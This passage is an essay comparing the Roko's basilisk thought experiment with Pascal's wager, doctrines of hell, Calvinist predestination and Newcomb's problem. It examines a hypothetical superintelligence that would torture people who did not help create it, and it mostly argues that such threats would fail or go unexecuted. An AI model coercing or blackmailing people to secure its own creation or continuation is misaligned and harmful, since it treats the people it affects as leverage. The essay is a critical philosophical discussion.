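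The table leaves out one possible benefit. Roko's AI was supposed to prevent an enormous number of deaths, and if it came soon enough, it might prevent the hearer's. But people who had never heard of the basilisk would get the same benefit from everyone else's efforts. Telling someone would be good for them only if *their own* help made the AI arrive enough sooner to be worth more than 5 to them, and very few donors could expect that.

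### Blame and deterrence

Theologians excuse ignorant people because ignorant people are not to blame, and Roko's AI would spare them because a threat cannot influence them. These reasons lead to opposite results for someone who fully understands the threat but never gives in to threats. If punishment depends on blame, this person is in the worst position because they have no excuse. But an AI that punishes only to influence people has no more reason to threaten this person than to threaten the hunter. A nervous person who sincerely doubts the story may be blameless and still be a good target, because the threat could influence them.

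According to RationalWiki, Charles Stross objects to the basilisk mainly because the people it would punish bear little blame. If the AI develops by repeatedly improving itself, people alive today will have had only a remote part in creating it. Punishing them for not doing more would be "like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother" for failing to foresee him. Roko could reply that his AI does not care who is responsible. But Stross's point also applies to deterrence, since an AI gains little by frightening people whose help makes hardly any difference.

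Terence Penelhum argued that the divine plan behind Pascal's wager is immoral, because it deprives honest unbelievers of eternal happiness when their unbelief is not their fault, and that anyone who takes the bet becomes complicit in it. Philip Quinn replied that if God treats unbelievers justly, he may still be more generous to believers than they deserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Pascal never says whether unbelievers get justice. Quinn's reply can't be used to defend the basilisk, because Roko admitted that its punishment would be unjust. Penelhum's charge of complicity is also stronger against the basilisk, because its donors would be paying to create the torturer, whereas believing in God does not bring him into existence.

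### Why carry out the threat?

By the time an AI that punishes only to influence people exists, those people have either helped or not, so torturing them would use up resources and gain nothing. Yudkowsky called this "the most blatant obstacle" to the argument in a 2014 explanation on Reddit, which LessWrong's wiki article quotes at length. He did not think it was decisive, because the objection assumes causal decision theory. Theories designed to let copies of an agent cooperate, including his own, might also give an agent a reason to carry out its threats.

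Yudkowsky also objected that, even if such a theory is right, the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it then tortured no one. To be sure it was not bluffing, a person would need to know in great detail how it reasoned. He wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even if they tried.

People can also resolve to ignore such threats altogether. RationalWiki's editors argue that this works however good the AI's simulations are. If the AI can predict people accurately, it will see that threats do not move them and will not make any. If it cannot predict even that, its simulation of them is too poor to count as them, and they have nothing to fear from what happens to it. (The simulation might feel differently.)

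In a comment about threats in general, Yudkowsky imagines dividing $10 with another person. He thinks $5 each is fair, but the other person demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability of slightly less than 5/6. The other person would then get slightly less than $5 on average, and would have done better to ask for a fair share. LessWrong's editors concede that nobody had worked out a formal theory of how to be immune to blackmail when they wrote. Advice to ignore a threat is also much harder to follow than to give, especially for someone lying awake at night.

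The first objection also applies to hell, if the purpose of hell is to deter. After the Last Judgment there is nobody left to deter, and a merciful God could let everyone off. John Tillotson, soon to be Archbishop of Canterbury, argued something close to this in a 1690 sermon, saying that whoever makes a threat remains free not to carry it out. Most defenders of hell say instead that God punishes sinners because they deserve it, or that the damned have shut themselves out. If sinners deserve punishment, they still deserve it when there is nobody left to deter. But the defender then has to argue that a human being can deserve endless punishment, which many people find the hardest part to accept.

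Ignoring the threat would not protect anyone from such a God, because it works only against someone who punishes to change what people do. A missionary would probably add that he is warning people, not threatening them, like a doctor who tells a smoker about lung cancer. The comparison seems fair if hell is simply what life without God is like, but less fair if God chose what would happen to people who reject him, since doctors don't cause the cancer they warn about.

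### The duty to keep quiet

Unlike missionaries, believers in the basilisk have a duty not to spread their news. Roth's narrator says they kept it to themselves not exactly because it was bad, but because it was "so disconcertingly consequential".

Yudkowsky thought that hearing the argument could not do anyone any good, so even a small chance of harm was reason enough not to post it. He compared posting it to the crime in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which vandals paint walls with an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. The same reasoning would apply to a missionary who believed that people who had never heard the gospel were all safe from hell and that hearing it would do them no other good, but probably no missionary has ever believed both.

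This duty applies only to people who have not yet heard. Those who have heard and are frightened need to hear more, especially why the argument probably fails. According to RationalWiki's editors, the discussions that LessWrong's moderators deleted were full of counterarguments, so the ban made reassurance harder to find for the people who most needed it. Yudkowsky was reluctant to explain even the argument's flaws, in case somebody worked out how to repair them. The priest does not have this problem and can stay to answer the hunter's questions.

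In Roth's story, keeping quiet doesn't work. Enough engineers hear about the basilisk and take it seriously that they eventually build it. It treats the world at large very well, but it finds its own existence unbearably boring and takes revenge on the people who helped create it. It does not harm those who tried to stop it.

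## Comparisons with Calvinism

Pascal's wager assumes that people can improve their chance of heaven by deciding how to live. Calvinists, who follow the sixteenth-century French reformer John Calvin, instead teach that God decided everyone's fate before creating the world and that nothing anyone does can change it. Roko's AI seems more like Pascal's God than the Calvinist one, since it punishes people for what they did. The essayist Ed Simon nevertheless compared the AI to the God of a famous Calvinist preacher.

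### Simon's "Digital Calvinists"

Simon calls people who fear the basilisk "Digital Calvinists" in Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence*. The title alludes to "Sinners in the Hands of an Angry God", a sermon that Jonathan Edwards, a minister from Massachusetts, preached on 8 July 1741 at Enfield, in what is now Connecticut. Edwards told his listeners that God "abhors you, and is dreadfully provoked", and they screamed and sobbed.

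One similarity he sees is total power over the sinner. Edwards warned that God could cast the wicked into hell at any moment, and Roko's AI would be nearly omnipotent. But Edwards's God already holds the sinner in his hands, whereas the AI doesn't exist yet and wants the sinner's help to come into existence. The AI would also have to reconstruct people who died long before, and RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* objects that the information needed for this would no longer exist. Edwards's God also doesn't have to worry about being tested, whereas the AI, the article adds, could never be sure it was not in a simulation run by a stronger AI to see whether it would torture anyone.

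Simon also notes that both punishments are supposed to look evil only from a human point of view. Edwards thought that people fail to see how wicked they are and that God was right to punish them. Simon quotes a Business Insider writer's description of Roko's AI as "a seemingly evil AI who's only acting in the world's best interests". The two defences differ, because Edwards believed that the damned deserve hell, while Roko called his AI's punishment unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian", meaning that it would hurt some people to benefit others. People can also follow the AI's reasons without a superhuman point of view, since Roko explained them in a paragraph.

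The third likeness concerns certainty. Simon writes that Edwards's listeners and the basilisk's believers were both certain about the nature of reality but uncertain of their own place in it. A Calvinist is sure that God has chosen only some people, but may not know whether he is one of them. A donor who accepted Roko's argument would be sure that the AI would punish people who gave too little, but would not know how much was enough.

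It is hard to find donors who were so certain, and even Roko was far from certain. Simon says the Digital Calvinists fear the basilisk as much as any sinner at Enfield feared God. But Rob Bensinger, in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, disputes that LessWrong's members generally accepted the argument, and only a minority in the 2016 survey reported any anxiety. Simon's counterpart to the screaming congregation is Yudkowsky's statement that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". In the same comment, Yudkowsky said he hoped that the ideas in the post were false, a hope Edwards did not have about his sermon.

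Some readers of the basilisk did suffer, however, and so did some of Edwards's listeners. In 1735, during an earlier revival in his town of Northampton, his uncle Joseph Hawley killed himself in despair about his soul. Edwards knew what such preaching could do to people but continued because he thought they were in danger whether or not anyone warned them.

### Election and works

Unconditional election is the doctrine that God chose whom to save without regard to anything they would do. Calvin wrote that "eternal life is foreordained for some, eternal damnation for others". The Westminster Confession states that God chose "without any foresight of faith, or good works". An assembly of mostly English ministers completed the Confession in 1646, and many Presbyterian churches still use it.

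Calvinists think that, because of total depravity, God could not have chosen people for their faith. Total depravity means that sin has damaged every part of human nature, including the will, not that everyone is as bad as possible. People left to themselves therefore never truly turn to God. Those who do turn to him do so because God has changed them first, so their faith is a result of election and can't be the reason for it.

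Roko's AI judges people entirely by their works, and they can appease it by paying. Edwards, by contrast, told the people at Enfield that however much they prayed or troubled themselves about religion, God owed them nothing until they believed in Christ. In Calvinism, everyone deserves hell from the beginning and God rescues some, whereas everyone starts out safe from the basilisk and a few people put themselves in danger by learning too much and giving too little.

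A worried donor looks more like the young Martin Luther than like a Calvinist. As a friar, Luther confessed his sins for hours at a time and still could not believe he had done enough. He eventually concluded, as Calvin later did, that nobody could do enough and that God saves people through faith, as a gift. Protestant doctrine was therefore partly meant to cure the kind of anxiety that Roko's argument produces about whether one has given enough, though it gave some people a new anxiety about whether God had chosen them. Roko's proposed escape, buying a lottery ticket with the right intention, also recalls the indulgences that Luther attacked in 1517, which offered relief from punishment after death for a modest payment.

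One detail of Roko's post sounds Calvinist, probably by accident. If the AI punished "the least generous half" of the donors, extra generosity could not reduce the number of victims, because any donor who moved into the upper half would push someone else out of it. The Westminster assembly likewise declared that the number of the elect cannot rise or fall. But a donor could still save himself by taking another's place in the upper half, which is impossible under unconditional election.

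### The hunter's question, put to a Calvinist

Unlike Dillard's priest, a strict Calvinist missionary would have told the hunter that ignorance could not keep him out of hell.

A Calvinist missionary would deny that the hunter knew nothing about God. In Romans 1:20, Paul writes that God's power and divinity are visible in the created world, so that people are "without excuse". Calvin took this to mean that nobody can plead ignorance at God's judgment. He also thought that God had planted some awareness of himself in every human mind, and that people suppress it. On his reading, the hunter could learn enough about God from the sea and the sky to be guilty, but not enough to be saved, because he could not learn about Christ from them.

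The Westminster assembly then ruled out salvation for non-Christians who follow their conscience, a possibility that Catholic teaching leaves open. Section 10.4 of the Confession says that people who do not profess Christianity cannot be saved, however diligently they live by "the light of nature" and the laws of their own religion, and calls the contrary opinion "very pernicious, and to be detested". The assembly's Larger Catechism gives the same answer in Question 60, which is specifically about people who have never heard the gospel.

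The joke doesn't work under Calvinism, because when the hunter asks, "Then why did you tell me?", the missionary can reply that the hunter was already lost and that hearing the gospel was his only hope. Calvinism is therefore a poor match for the basilisk on the point that made people think of the joke, since Roko's AI completely excuses people who don't know about it.

The Confession makes one exception, in section 10.3, for elect infants who die in infancy and other elect people who cannot be called by preaching. It says that Christ saves them through the Holy Spirit, who works "when, and where, and how he pleaseth". Most readers have taken the second group to be people with severe mental disabilities. The phrase "elect infants" leaves open whether any infants are lost, and in 1903 the main Presbyterian church in the northern United States declared that all who die in infancy are among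 the elect.

Some in the Reformed churches, the family to which Calvinists belong, were less strict about adults. Huldrych Zwingli, who led the Reformation in Zurich before Calvin, expected to find Socrates and Hercules in heaven, which appalled Luther. This was consistent with his belief in election, because a God who chooses freely can choose a pagan. A missionary who agreed with Zwingli would have to tell the hunter that he didn't know whether someone who had never heard of God would go to hell.

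The strict missionary must instead explain what telling the hunter can achieve if God settled the hunter's fate before the world began. In a possibly untrue story, when the young William Carey proposed sending missionaries abroad in the 1780s, an older Baptist minister told him to sit down, because God could convert the heathen without his help. Carey was also a Calvinist, but he went to India as a missionary. Calvinists usually answer that God decided on the means as well as the results, so if he has chosen the hunter to be saved, he has also arranged for someone to preach to him. The missionary doesn't know whom God has chosen and so preaches to everyone.

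In Calvinism, the missionary cannot save a hunter whom God has not chosen, and may have made his punishment worse. In Matthew 11, Jesus says that the judgment will be more bearable for Tyre and Sidon, two pagan cities, than for the towns that saw his miracles and did not repent. The hunter's complaint therefore still applies, but only if he is not one of the elect, and neither he nor the missionary can know whether he is.

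### Predestination and Newcomb's problem

A better case for the likeness comes from decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to a wide audience in 1969, a being extremely good at predicting people offers a player two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The being fills the boxes before the player chooses.

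If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, people who take only the second box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000. But the money is already in the second box or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

Bertram (2012), in *Max Weber's Newcomb problem*, found the same structure in the sociologist Max Weber's view that Calvinists worked hard and saved their money because they hoped to see signs that God had chosen them. Partying is more fun than working, whether one is going to heaven or to hell, so a Calvinist whose fate is fixed seems better off partying. But partying would be evidence that he was damned, and he badly wants to be one of the chosen, so he works.

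Bertram acknowledged that the idea was not new. A commenter found it in a 1987 textbook and added that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had connected Newcomb's problem with Edwards's struggle over predestination. Another commenter mentioned LessWrong, whose members mostly favour taking one box. This commenter thought the commitments behind that choice left them vulnerable to the basilisk, and the link to Calvinism made them "a little more comprehensible".

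Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, because it tells people to choose the act that would be the best news about the state of the world. *The Puritans would one-box* (2023) argues that people were using this theory for religious reasons in the seventeenth century. Howell, in *Predestination and the Wagers of Sin*, calls Calvinists "one-boxers ahead of their time". He also presents the opposing argument by imagining that Satan knows whether a man called Jacob is one of the elect. In either case, Satan would advise Jacob to sin, and the advice would be good. Howell's Calvinist replies that everyone who acts on this argument seems to end up in hell.

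People also behave this way outside religion. The psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had volunteers hold a hand in icy water for as long as they could bear it, then exercise and do it again. Between the two attempts, they told some volunteers that people with healthy hearts tolerate more pain after exercise, and told others the reverse. Those who believed that greater tolerance was a good sign kept their hands in longer the second time, although this could not change what kind of heart they had.

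The heart experiment is closer to Calvinism than Newcomb's problem is. kallisti, a LessWrong user, points out that Calvinism's God does not choose the elect by predicting what they will do. His choice makes them live well, whereas Newcomb's being fills the box because of how the player is going to reason. kallisti concludes that functional decision theory, a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and living a life of debauchery under Calvinism. Howell misses this difference, because his God picks the elect by foreseeing who will avoid sin. That is closer to the view of Jacobus Arminius, a Dutch theologian who thought that God chose those whose faith he foresaw. A Calvinist synod condemned Arminius's followers in 1619.

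A Calvinist might also doubt that good behaviour is much evidence of election when someone behaves well in order to have that evidence. Puritan preachers often worried about hypocrites, who did all the right things but had not been changed by God. Calvin told people to look to Christ for assurance of their election rather than to their own merits.

Newcomb's problem is part of the background to Roko's argument, because Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory to handle cases like it. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* likens the choice facing someone who hears of the basilisk to the choice between Newcomb's boxes. But Newcomb's player chooses after the predictor has filled the boxes, and the Calvinist lives after God has decided, while Roko's donors act before the AI decides what to do about them. If the AI is going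 to punish people who gave too little, giving more is a way to escape punishment, whereas the Calvinist's good works are only a sign that he will escape it.

The AI chooses after everything is settled. The donors have already given or not, based on what they predicted it would do, so torturing them brings in no more money, just as leaving the $1,000 behind puts nothing into the other box. Roko's argument works only if the AI is the kind of player who takes one box anyway, and if the donors can predict this. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is almost never wrong, but here the predictors are humans trying to foresee a superintelligence's decisions, which RationalWiki compares to an ant trying to model a human.
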